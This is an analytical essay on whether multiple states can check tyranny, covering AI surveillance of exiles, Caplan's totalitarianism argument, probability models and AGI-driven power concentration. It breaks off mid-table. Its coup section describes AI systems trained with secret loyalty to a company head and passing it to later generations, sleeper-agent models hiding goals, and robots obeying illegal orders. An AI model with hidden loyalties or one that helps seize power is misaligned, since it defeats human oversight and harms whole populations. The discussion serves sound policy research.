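Artificial intelligence could make it harder to leave. East Germany needed a wall and tens of thousands of border troops to keep its people in, whereas software could identify people likely to flee before they set off. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted ChatGPT's help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would have compared travel bookings with police records. The request is evidence of what officials want, but it does not show that such a system exists.

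Automated border checks also affect admission. The European Union's Entry/Exit System, phased in between October 2025 and April 2026, records the faces and fingerprints of most short-term visitors from outside the Union. This makes false identities much harder to use, which helps to catch criminals, but false papers have also saved refugees. In 1940 Hirschman obtained forged passports in Marseille for a rescue network run by the American journalist Varian Fry, which helped around 2,000 people, including Arendt, escape from France.

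AI may also speed up decisions on asylum claims. In a British government trial reported in 2025, a tool that summarised asylum interviews saved officials an average of 23 minutes per case, but 9% of its summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview. Faster decisions would help refugees who now wait for years, but countries that use similar tools could make the same mistakes.

The most worrying evidence concerns protection after arrival. Watching exiles once required agents who spoke their language and could join their meetings. In February 2025 OpenAI described users who had worked on the code and sales material for a tool meant to monitor foreign social media for protests against China and report them to the Chinese authorities. A year later it described a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT to keep records of a campaign against critics abroad.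 According to those records, operatives had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident in the United States.

A host country can also use these tools against the foreigners it has admitted. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The same method would let a host government find critics of any foreign ally it wanted to please.

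AI has made it easier to give ideas refuge. A downloadable language model that fits on a laptop can contain much of the history that a government has deleted, and it works offline. But people can also learn from a model that omits this history. In January 2025 the software company Promptfoo tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on 1,360 questions about subjects sensitive in China and got refusals to about 85% of them. Because DeepSeek had published the model, the American company Perplexity could retrain it to answer such questions, and it released the new version the next month. Readers in America could then get answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, while people in China who used DeepSeek's own service still could not.

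## Outside rivals as a limit on bad or tyrannical rule

Even if it takes in no refugees, a free country can weaken a neighboring tyranny by defeating it in war, threatening to punish its atrocities, or being a visibly better place to live. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan argues that comparison with better places did much to end the worst regimes of the twentieth century. Under a world government, people would have no other country to compare with their own.

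Caplan uses "totalitarian" for governments that try to remake human nature, as Stalin's, Hitler's and Mao's did. Ordinary dictatorships, which mainly demand obedience, have been much more durable, and his argument applies to them only weakly.

### Why the successor matters

Caplan argues that bad governance is not what makes totalitarian regimes fall. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good. In his view, reform came because the leadership changed. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, but neither ensured that his successor would be equally committed.

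Successors in a totalitarian state lose faith partly because of what they know about other countries. The regime can keep most citizens ignorant of foreign prosperity, but senior officials, one of whom will be the next leader, travel and see it for themselves. The regime can cut itself off, as Albania and North Korea did, but it then struggles to borrow foreign ideas and its economy falls behind those of its free neighbours, until they can overthrow it at little risk to themselves.

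A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help it, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime". A few totalitarian superpowers, like the three in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable. The danger to them would be secession, because each new country might become free and make the others look bad.

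Bostrom, who co-edited the book, suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might guard against a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan agrees that a world government would almost certainly begin as a democracy, but he worries about what would happen if it decayed and there were no free country left outside it.

### How past regimes ended

Nazi Germany's enemies conquered it twelve years after Hitler took power, before it had to replace him. Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life if he had pursued the less aggressive foreign policy his generals preferred. Foreign rivals were decisive, but not all of them were free countries. The Soviet Union did most of the fighting against Germany on land. Similarly, communist Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia in 1979. Neighbours can stop a tyranny without setting a better example, though the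 people they rescue may get another tyranny, as Poles did after 1945.

The Soviet Union and China fit Caplan's theory better. After Stalin's death in 1953, Nikita Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and told the party that Stalin had been a tyrant. Mikhail Gorbachev, who began the reforms that ended Soviet communism, had toured Western Europe in the 1970s. China's Deng Xiaoping visited Japanese factories in 1978, shortly before launching his own reforms. But contact with richer countries is only one explanation. Stalin's successors had lived in fear of him, so they had good reason to stop the killing of party officials whatever they thought of the West.

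The collapse of communism in Eastern Europe is weaker evidence than the number of countries suggests. Soviet tanks had crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and the Czechoslovak reforms in 1968. In 1989 Gorbachev did not send tanks, and six communist governments lost power within the year. Caplan treats the whole collapse as basically one observation.

A larger set of cases seems at first to contradict him. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in power after one year in 87% of cases and after five years in 76%. After other changes of leader, such as coups and revolts, only 32% of regimes lasted five years. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor explain that the officials around a dictator supported him until his death, and usually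 prefer a new leader to a fight in which they could lose their positions.

These figures weaken the hope that a dictator's death will bring freedom. They do less damage to Caplan's argument, because most of the 79 rulers were not totalitarian and because a regime can change greatly while staying in power. The Soviet and Chinese communist parties both ruled for more than five years after Stalin and Mao died, but killed far fewer people than before. Caplan can fairly say that succession softened these regimes, although it did not quickly end them.

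### Who notices the better example?

Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, gives the example set by free countries a broader role than Caplan does, arguing that it makes a tyranny's ordinary subjects restless as well as its leaders. East Germany is a good test of this claim because most of its people could watch West German television, while those in a few areas, such as the valley around Dresden, could not.

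In *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller used that difference and surveys that the East German government had kept secret. They found that people who could receive Western television were happier with their lives and supported their own government more strongly. The likely reason, according to Hainmueller's summary in *Media Effects*, is that East Germans watched it mainly for entertainment. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern later looked for evidence that the broadcasts had helped mobilise the 1989 protests and found none.

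This is a serious problem for the claim that a free neighbour's example stirs up the public. East Germans clearly knew that life was better in the West, since so many fled there, but watching it every evening doesn't seem to have made them rebel. Caplan's claim is about the few people who might become leaders, so a survey of ordinary viewers can't test it.

### North Korea

North Korea's regime has survived even though South Koreans, who speak the same language and live just across the border, have average incomes roughly thirty times as high. The Kim family has ruled since 1948 and has twice passed power from father to son, after deaths in 1994 and 2011 (Carnegie Endowment, 2015). Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, so even an heir who has seen a rich democracy may continue his family's system. A hereditary ruler has more to lose from reform than a party official does,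 so a dynasty may be the best solution totalitarians have found to the problem of succession.

Caplan could reply that he expected hermit states to last for a few generations before their neighbours overwhelmed them. But his prediction has no deadline, and nuclear weapons have made it less likely to come true. North Korea fell far behind economically, as he would expect, but since it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, no government has been able to remove the Kims without much risk to itself.

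Other countries can support a tyrannical regime as well as act as its rivals. Chinese troops saved the North Korean regime from defeat in 1950, and foreign food aid helped it through the famine of the 1990s.

### Foreign enemies as a pretext

When Caplan outlined his argument on Econlib in 2005, a reader named Herb Kahler objected that despots use foreign enemies to justify extraordinary powers, an excuse a world government would not have. Hitler blamed Germany's troubles on the reparations it owed after the First World War, and Fidel Castro blamed Cuba's on the United States. Orwell made a similar point about his three superpowers, which prop one another up "like three sheaves of corn".

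There is good evidence that conflict abroad can strengthen a regime. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the first chapter of a 2022 book by the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, compares 20 autocracies that came from violent social revolutions with the other autocracies established since 1900. About 71% of the revolutionary regimes lasted at least 30 years, against 19% of the others. Every communist regime that survived into this century came to power through violent revolution.

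Levitsky and Way attribute this to the conflicts that follow a revolution. The new government attacks powerful interests at home and abroad, and often has to fight a war as a result. Some regimes lose and disappear, as the Khmer Rouge did. Those that survive have united leaders, a loyal army and police, and no organised opposition. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes* (2022), Way said that a cautious new dictator would look for friends, but that Lenin, Stalin and Mao lashed out at the whole capitalist world, and that the fight helped them last.

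The comparison cannot separate the effect of foreign hostility from that of the revolution itself, which destroys many domestic rivals without outside help. Even so, the comparison makes it hard to believe that foreign threats generally weaken a tyrant.

But a world tyrant would still find enemies at home, as Stalin did when he persecuted better-off peasants as "kulaks" and Mao did when he hunted for "capitalist roaders" in his own party. Kahler also assumed that a world federation would need only police, not an army, but police strong enough to hold it together could probably do most of what an army does.

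Foreign rivals restrain some tyrants even when they do not shorten the tyrants' rule. Somin points out that a world government with the only nuclear weapons could destroy a rebellious city without fearing retaliation. National dictators have some reason to fear intervention if they use such weapons on their own people, though often not enough. Saddam Hussein killed thousands of Kurds with poison gas at Halabja in 1988, and no government intervened. Bashar al-Assad agreed to give up Syria's chemical weapons in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, but his forces used sarin again in 2017.

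A free country can strengthen a rival tyranny by threatening it and, at the same time, weaken it by setting a better example. For decades the Soviet government used the threat of invasion to demand obedience, while its officials gradually learned how much better their enemies lived. Free countries are therefore probably more dangerous to a tyranny when they trade with it and receive its officials than when they threaten to invade.

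### How likely is a lasting world tyranny?

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He also says how the estimate would change under various conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to decide how to use it | 3% |
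| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan admits that the numbers involve guesswork, and he offers no calculation. He defends them as a way to make disagreements clear, which is reasonable, but they are inconsistent with another of his claims. A totalitarian world government requires the number of countries to fall to one. If the chance of lasting tyranny is 25% in that case and 5% overall, the chance of the world uniting must be about 20%. Caplan writes in the same chapter that world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than half, his overall estimate should be above 12.5%.

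Caplan's estimate of 0.1% is also weak evidence that separate countries protect freedom. It applies only if the number of countries never falls, a condition that nearly rules out a world government of any kind. All of the countries might still become tyrannies one by one, and Caplan gives no estimate for that.

Other estimates are no firmer. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, written for 80,000 Hours, Stephen Clare multiplies three guesses covering roughly the next century: a 25% chance that technology, particularly AI, will make permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that somebody will then attempt it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. The result is about 0.3%. Caplan's 5% over a thousand years works out at about 0.5% per century, but he is estimating a different event. Althaus, who thinks the danger is considerably greater, reported the figure in Clare's article as 1 in 30,000,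 about a hundred times lower than the one it now gives.

Caplan wrote on Econlib that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. His numbers are best read as a claim that unification would make lasting tyranny much more likely. That claim rests on the historical argument, which only a handful of cases support.

### Correcting Somin's arithmetic

Somin supposes that a democratic world government has a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship. Over a century, he writes, this adds up to a 37% chance. The mistake appears in Somin's *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017) and again in the later Cato Institute version. A government with a 1% yearly risk has a 99% chance of getting through each year, so its chance of getting through a hundred years is:

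0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

This is the chance of escaping dictatorship. The chance of falling into it is 63%, so the correct figure makes Somin's point stronger.

This estimate depends on the 1% figure, however, which Somin chose only as an illustration. He suspects that the true risk would be higher, because most of the world's people have little or no experience of stable democracy. If careful design cut the risk to 0.1% a year, the risk over a century would be about 10%. Dictatorship is also a much broader category than totalitarianism. If a world government existed, Somin guesses that the chance of totalitarianism over the next century or two would be "far less than 50 percent".

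### Ten jurisdictions instead of one

Separate countries become dictatorships too, so Somin's calculation needs something to compare it with. Suppose the world has ten independent jurisdictions of equal size. Each free one has a 1% chance every year of becoming a tyranny, and each tyranny has a 2% chance of becoming free. In the long run, the share of jurisdictions that are tyrannies averages:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.02) = 1/3

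At a typical moment, three or four of the ten are tyrannies. For the last free jurisdiction to fall, nine must already be tyrannies and the tenth must join them. The yearly chance of this is approximately:

10 × (1/3)⁹ × (2/3) × 0.01 ≈ 3 in a million

Over a thousand years, that comes to about 0.3%.

A single world government with the same two rates would also be a tyranny a third of the time, so in this model having ten jurisdictions does not reduce the average number of people who live under tyranny. Some people almost always do, but the chance that everyone does at the same time is tiny.

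Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how a world tyranny would end. If the world had the same 2% chance of recovering each year, the tyranny would last 50 years on average, which would be terrible but temporary. If countries recover from tyranny only because free countries exist, a world tyranny would be permanent. The chance of such a tyranny arising within a century would then be 63% under a single government and about 0.03% with ten jurisdictions. Most of the case for diversity as protection against tyranny therefore depends on Caplan's claim about why regimes change, which the record supports only in part.

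The figure of 3 in a million also depends on the assumption that jurisdictions rise and fall independently. Fairly small changes to the model raise the figure a great deal.

| Change to the model | Yearly chance that the last free jurisdiction falls |
|---|---|
| None | 3 in a million |
| Each tyranny adds 0.1 percentage points to every free jurisdiction's yearly risk | 60 in a million |
| A worldwide crisis, with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, topples every free government at once | 100 in a million |
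| Conquest reduces the ten jurisdictions to five | 350 in a million |
| Tyrannies have a 0.5% yearly chance of recovery instead of 2% | 600 in a million |

Contagion is the mildest change in the table, raising the last free jurisdiction's yearly risk from 1% to only 1.9% when the other nine are tyrannies. But it also makes the earlier falls more likely, so the chance of losing all ten increases about twentyfold. Freedom can spread in the same way, which would lower the risk. Somin thinks this happened when Spain and Portugal became democracies and helped to inspire Latin America.

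A shared crisis matters because adding jurisdictions does not protect against it, just as adding backup components does not protect against what engineers call a common-cause failure. Conquest does more harm than the table shows, because a conqueror who has absorbed half the world could go on to take the rest. The low recovery rate would be appropriate if most tyrannies were like North Korea.

These dangers also tend to occur together. Between the world wars, dictators took over most of central, eastern and southern Europe in less than twenty years. Some had imitated Mussolini, the Depression weakened many elected governments at once, and Germany then conquered most of the continent's remaining democracies. Under the model's assumptions, so many countries would almost never fall so quickly.

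### A competent government with the wrong goal

A world government could do lasting harm without becoming tyrannical. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Robin Hanson worries about one that governs competently and keeps its people content while pursuing a poor goal. Hanson invented futarchy, a system in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If futarchy works as well as he hopes, it would make much larger governments practical, perhaps including a world government.

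Suppose people told a world government to preserve itself for as long as possible and to please its residents in the meantime. Hanson thinks it might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, while "cultural drift" slowly shrank humanity towards extinction. Cultural drift is his term for changes in a society's habits that harm its survival when no competition weeds them out. This could happen without secret police, and citizens might vote for every step.

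Rivals would help by showing the results of different goals. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson expects that some places would use stronger government to become much healthier while others would decline faster, which would be painful for a time but good in the long run. This requires several governments, because a world government would choose one goal for everybody.

Hanson doubts that an early world government would last. He thinks existing kinds of government are less competent and less accountable at larger scales, and that many people would consider a world government illegitimate. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he adds another reason by comparing global governance with large software systems, ageing firms and old empires. All three become hard to change as their parts come to depend on one another in more ways, and eventually something newer replaces them.

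Ageing institutions are usually replaced by rivals from outside. Customers leave an old firm for a younger one, and invaders have ended many ageing empires. A world government would have no outside rivals, so it might become rigid and incompetent and still remain in power for a long time.

In *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson argues that once technological progress is complete, a world government would no longer need to be flexible or inventive. It would only have to keep control of the Earth and stop anyone from leaving to settle other stars. He considers such a government the greatest long-run obstacle to humanity's spread through the galaxy. A reader replied that it would have to keep control for as long as the planet could support advanced life, about half a billion years by Hanson's estimate, because otherwise a later civilisation could try again.

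All of this is speculative, and no national government has tried futarchy. Having separate countries also does not guarantee protection against cultural drift. Hanson's usual example of such drift is low birth rates, and more than half of the world's countries already have too few births to replace their populations, even though there is no world government.

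## Whether states could still check one another once AI is powerful

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and so have the plotters who overthrow them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how military coups work. Soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side. Plotters with a tenth of the army can therefore win if they capture the radio station, announce that the generals support them, and meet no visible resistance. But they still have to run the country afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because so many people were unhappy with it.

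### How AI could remove the checks inside a country

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and robots that can replace soldiers.

A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey nobody else. Soldiers in an established democracy would probably refuse to close the legislature by force, but a robot would do whatever its training led it to do. If its makers trained it to follow both the law and the president, without specifying which comes first, it might carry out an illegal order. Strikes would also become ineffective once AI could do the strikers' work. Davidson adds in the interview that plotters could succeed with only 10% of the machines loyal to them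 if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

The head of an AI company could also order its systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty on until an army bought the product. Inspectors might miss it if their own AI was weaker than the company's or if the company limited what they could see. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, though in 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to detect.

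Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. Rising costs already limit the number of leading developers. If AI research can be automated, the first company to automate it could pull far ahead of its rivals, with few human employees left to object. Its leaders, or officials who controlled it, could then hack other people's military robots or secretly build their own.

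Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, and all three dangers require AI far beyond what existed when the report came out. The argument about loyal workforces seems the strongest, because it depends only on capable machines that follow orders, which armies usually want. Secret loyalties are harder to assess, since methods of detecting them will improve too. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no one person command enough of it to stage a coup. They admit that a determined leader could remove many such safeguards.

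### What other governments could do

An AI-enabled ruler might never have to trust a successor. Forethought's coup report suggests that such a ruler could use AI to preserve and pursue the same goals far into the future. Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes soften when a new leader with doubts takes over, and using AI this way would prevent that. A ruler who didn't have to worry about disobedient soldiers or doubtful successors would mainly have foreign governments to fear.

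If a small group seized power in a country that led in AI, foreign governments could shelter the group's opponents, freeze its assets and stop selling the country parts for making computer chips. They could hardly invade the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons. They might also be slow to act, since skilful plotters would claim to be the lawful government and many foreign governments would wait to see who won.

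Other states would have more influence before AI becomes powerful. Davidson and his co-authors want allied countries to help oversee any centralised AI project, and they want several countries to develop advanced AI and make the chips it needs. One of their models is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. But a veto gives a partner little influence once the leading country can manage without that partner. Britain consented to the bomb's use in July 1945, a month before Hiroshima. In 1946 Congress sharply restricted the sharing of nuclear information, and in January 1948, when only the United States had the bomb, Britain gave up its veto.

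### From the first AGI project to a world government

A takeover of the leading country might also become a takeover of the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from a line of research that its author has put aside, considers how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could come to govern everyone, even without a coup. The argument has five steps:

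1. People find out how to make AGI reliably do what its controllers want.
2. The project's governing board has the final say over what its AGI obeys, and so over the systems that the AGI builds.
3. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.
4. Superintelligence gives the project a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The project might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system.
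5. Nobody stops the project in time.

The board would then decide what happened to the world. It could share its power, for example by publishing its models, but only if it wanted to.

The third and fourth steps need progress that is fast, lasts a long time and does not depend on people outside the project. Faster progress makes a short lead worth more. Suppose a rival is three months behind when the leader's AI makes research ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old rate. If progress soon stalls, though, the rival catches up. Forethought says only that the extreme case cannot be ruled out, and does not claim to know how fast, sustained or concentrated progress will be.

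The fifth step depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. If a government runs the project, other countries could demand a copy of the AI by threatening war or refusing to supply essential chip-making parts.

Forethought concludes that this possibility strengthens the case for a project run jointly by several democracies. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The note favours democracies over a project open to every country partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join, the figure was 31%. Members would have fixed shares of the vote, so that none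 could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

The agreement among members of an AGI project would be temporary, like the first agreement for Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which its members replaced after several years. Intelsat's members could renegotiate on fairly equal terms because a lead in satellites did not let any of them conquer the rest. Members of an AGI project might not be able to rule out one of them using AGI to do so.

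The note acknowledges that a coalition containing the whole chip supply chain would be harder for outsiders to restrain than a single country would be. The proposal therefore replaces some of the checks between states with checks inside the project. That could be worthwhile if one country would otherwise dominate all the others, but could be a mistake if several would have kept pace with one another.

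### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might also come to dominate the others peacefully, by growing faster than they do. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the argument begins with a change in how economies grow. Today, if two countries both grow by 3% a year, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Its growth rate may then rise with its size. If Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant, its output after t years is:

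Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose one bloc starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%, and k is set so that they initially grow by 6% and 4% a year.

| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The equation gives infinite output in the seventeenth year, so it must fail before then. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth nearly this much.

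If other countries traded freely with one another and had the same technology, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter, so the others would outgrow it. But Forethought thinks the United States could reach about 70% through its lead in AI, if its rise resembled Britain's in the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

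The best objection is that technology spreads. Other countries can copy a discovery for much less than it cost to make. American AI companies would also want foreign customers, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If an American system taught German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, Germany would have the robots. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only if it made a determined effort to stop this spread. That effort would most likely come from an American-led bloc that wants to exclude authoritarian countries, or from a small group that has seized power.

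Current American policy could both widen and narrow the gap between the United States and other countries. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when some economies left the others behind, and describes American dominance as the government's aim. But the government hopes to achieve dominance partly by exporting technology, which helps other countries learn.

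A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* doubts that leaks would continue once AI systems replaced a company's staff, because no human employees would be left to sell secrets or spy. The commenter argues that even a small country could then outgrow the rest if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or embargoed it. This is plausible for secret research, but a foreign buyer could still take a robot apart to learn how it works.

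A bloc that outgrew everyone else might not stay together. In Forethought's example, 51 of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. If the 51 foresee this, they might prefer never to form the bloc, though a shared ideology could persuade them that they were safe from a second split.

A country's lead in technology would shrink once there was nothing left to invent, but the country could make its advantage permanent by claiming most of the solar system while it was ahead. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so such a country could remain richer than all the others combined.

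### One Western project or several

Some people want to merge the leading American and allied developers into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares this with keeping them separate. A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though it might encourage China to go faster. It would leave thieves fewer places to attack, but they might try harder because the target would be more valuable.

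The clearest difference between competing companies and a single project is how much they concentrate power. Competing companies have the skill to examine one another's products and a reason to expose faults. They also have to sell good systems to the public to stay in business. A single project could promise to share its AI and accept outside oversight, but breaking that promise would not put it out of business. Forethought's coup report adds that, with a single project, the government and army would depend on one supplier, so a hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect every system they used.

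Forethought's best guess is that merging the projects would do more harm than good, though it considers the overall question very unclear. It argues for a joint project of democracies only on the assumption that the first project is likely to become a world government, so the two positions are consistent.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* applies the case for having several AI projects to the whole world. It argues that many independent users and developers find faults that one organisation misses, and that if one project seemed about to dominate everyone, a nuclear-armed rival might attack first. The essay also concedes that more actors would have access to dangerous biology and cyberweapons, and that any of them might attempt a takeover. It presents its case as a reason to study a world of many AI powers more closely, and the evidence doesn't support much more than that.

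However, several companies in one country still fall under one jurisdiction, so a hospital in Osaka gains little from a second American supplier if Washington can restrict both. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records that the Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

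### How far behind the others are

A government cannot lose access to an open-weight model in this way, because anyone can download and keep one. Several of the best are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores by the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In the spring, the research group Epoch AI used its own index and found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

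Other estimates are longer. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for a public test, so the private results are probably more reliable. *What comes next with open models* puts the usual range at six to 18 months. All of these figures leave out the closed models that companies use internally before release.

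A lag of a few months is short by the standards of past military technology. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States did not establish a world government in that time. If AI continues to improve at a steady pace, China at least will remain close enough to prevent anyone from dominating it. With the same lag, China would be much less protected if AI research suddenly became ten times faster.

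### Sovereignty programmes and chips

Most other governments would need chips to run a good model even if they had one. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) distinguishes strong sovereignty, in which a country controls all the data, computing power, skilled people and energy its AI needs, from weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies control some of them. No country other than the United States and China is close to strong sovereignty.

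Brookings describes what several programmes have achieved. South Korea produced eight models in 2025 that Epoch AI considered notable, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. That is impressive for a country of its size, although its models are not as good as the best American or Chinese ones. Japan's Noetra project has 44 investors and is building AI for robots and factories, but it plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia. France's Mistral also relies on Nvidia's hardware, and on Microsoft for money and customers. In July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and, it hopes, €20 billion from investors. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion that year, much of it on AI.

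In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in using the best AI in their economies and governments. This would make them richer, but if the AI was foreign, they would also have more to lose if a supplier cut them off. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that technology companies, not only governments, could deny weaker states data, computing power or models during a dispute.

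American companies also need chip-making machines from Europe, memory chips from South Korea and specialised materials from Japan. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that holding such bottlenecks creates at least some mutual dependence. This is probably the most useful check that middle powers have, but it works slowly. An embargo would stop new chips from reaching American data centres but leave existing chips running, so it could come too late if the decisive progress took only a few months. Middle powers would also have to impose it jointly, which Washington may discourage. Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to tell partners they could not combine Pax Silica, an American-led supply chain agreement, with "duplicative initiatives" that conflicted with it. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter.

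Building AI at home can also make a government harder to restrain from within. Frazier argues that high costs and security rules favour a few companies with close ties to the state. A country with one national AI champion is less exposed to foreign pressure, but its army then depends on a single AI supplier, which is one of the conditions that make a coup easier.

### Surveillance for export

Foreign trade can strengthen tyranny as well as restrain it. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compared local police purchases of facial recognition technology in China with records of protests. Officials bought more of the technology after unrest, and places with more of it later saw fewer protests in conditions that normally encourage them, such as good weather. The companies that won these contracts later developed more software, including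 products for commercial customers.

This is some evidence against Caplan's expectation that a totalitarian state must fall behind its free neighbours, because in this industry the government's demand for political control helped its companies to innovate. But China was also trading heavily with the rest of the world, so the study does not show that a closed tyranny could do the same.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) examines international sales of facial recognition between 2008 and 2021, when Chinese companies made 201 export deals and American companies made 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China, above all in years when they had unrest at home. American sales did not show this pattern. The buyers' political institutions also tended to get worse around the time of the purchase. The technology did not necessarily cause this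 decline, because governments that already planned to crack down may have bought it in preparation.

Even so, a country that wants to control its people can now import the means instead of inventing them. In the earlier example of ten jurisdictions, this kind of contagion greatly raised the risk of worldwide tyranny. An imported system may also make the buyer vulnerable to the seller, if the seller can switch it off or has given it a hidden loyalty.

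### When many flags mean many powers

Suppose ten countries' armies all use AI from one company, and there is a 2% chance each year that somebody secretly gains control of the company's systems. The chance of losing all ten armies in a given year is then 2%, the same as if there were only one army. If five of them switch to a second company with the same, independent risk, the chance of losing all ten in the same year drops to 0.04%, but the chance of losing at least five nearly doubles, to about 4%.

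Separate suppliers must also be based in countries with separate governments, as the events of June 2026 showed. Their models must not share the same flaws, though AI advisers from different companies often do. A country that downloads a foreign model gains some freedom because nobody can take the model back, but it still needs inspectors who can find a hidden loyalty and enough chips to keep the model running during a dispute.

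By these standards, the world in late 2026 has two full AI powers, the United States and China. Europe, Japan and South Korea control things that both need and could together act as a third power, but only if they were willing to withhold those things jointly. Most other countries can still pass their own laws, admit refugees and criticise what they see abroad. Those freedoms protect people against many ordinary failures of government, but they would not stop a regime with a large lead in AI.

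How long states can keep checking one another depends mostly on the speed of AI progress. If AI improves steadily and the technology keeps spreading, there may be more AI powers in ten years than there are now. But if one project makes decades of progress in a year or two, even China might not be able to check it, and one government or company could make the important decisions for the whole world while other states remained formally independent.

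## Defection: the dangers that grow with the number of jurisdictions

When more governments can build powerful AI, it is harder for one of them to rule the rest. But each additional government could also allow a disaster, and some disasters would spread beyond its borders. A virus that escaped from a careless laboratory would infect people in countries that had banned the research that produced it.

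Preventing such disasters is a task where one failure ruins all. If each of n jurisdictions independently has a chance q of permitting a world-spanning disaster, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Jurisdictions | q = 0.01% | q = 0.1% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
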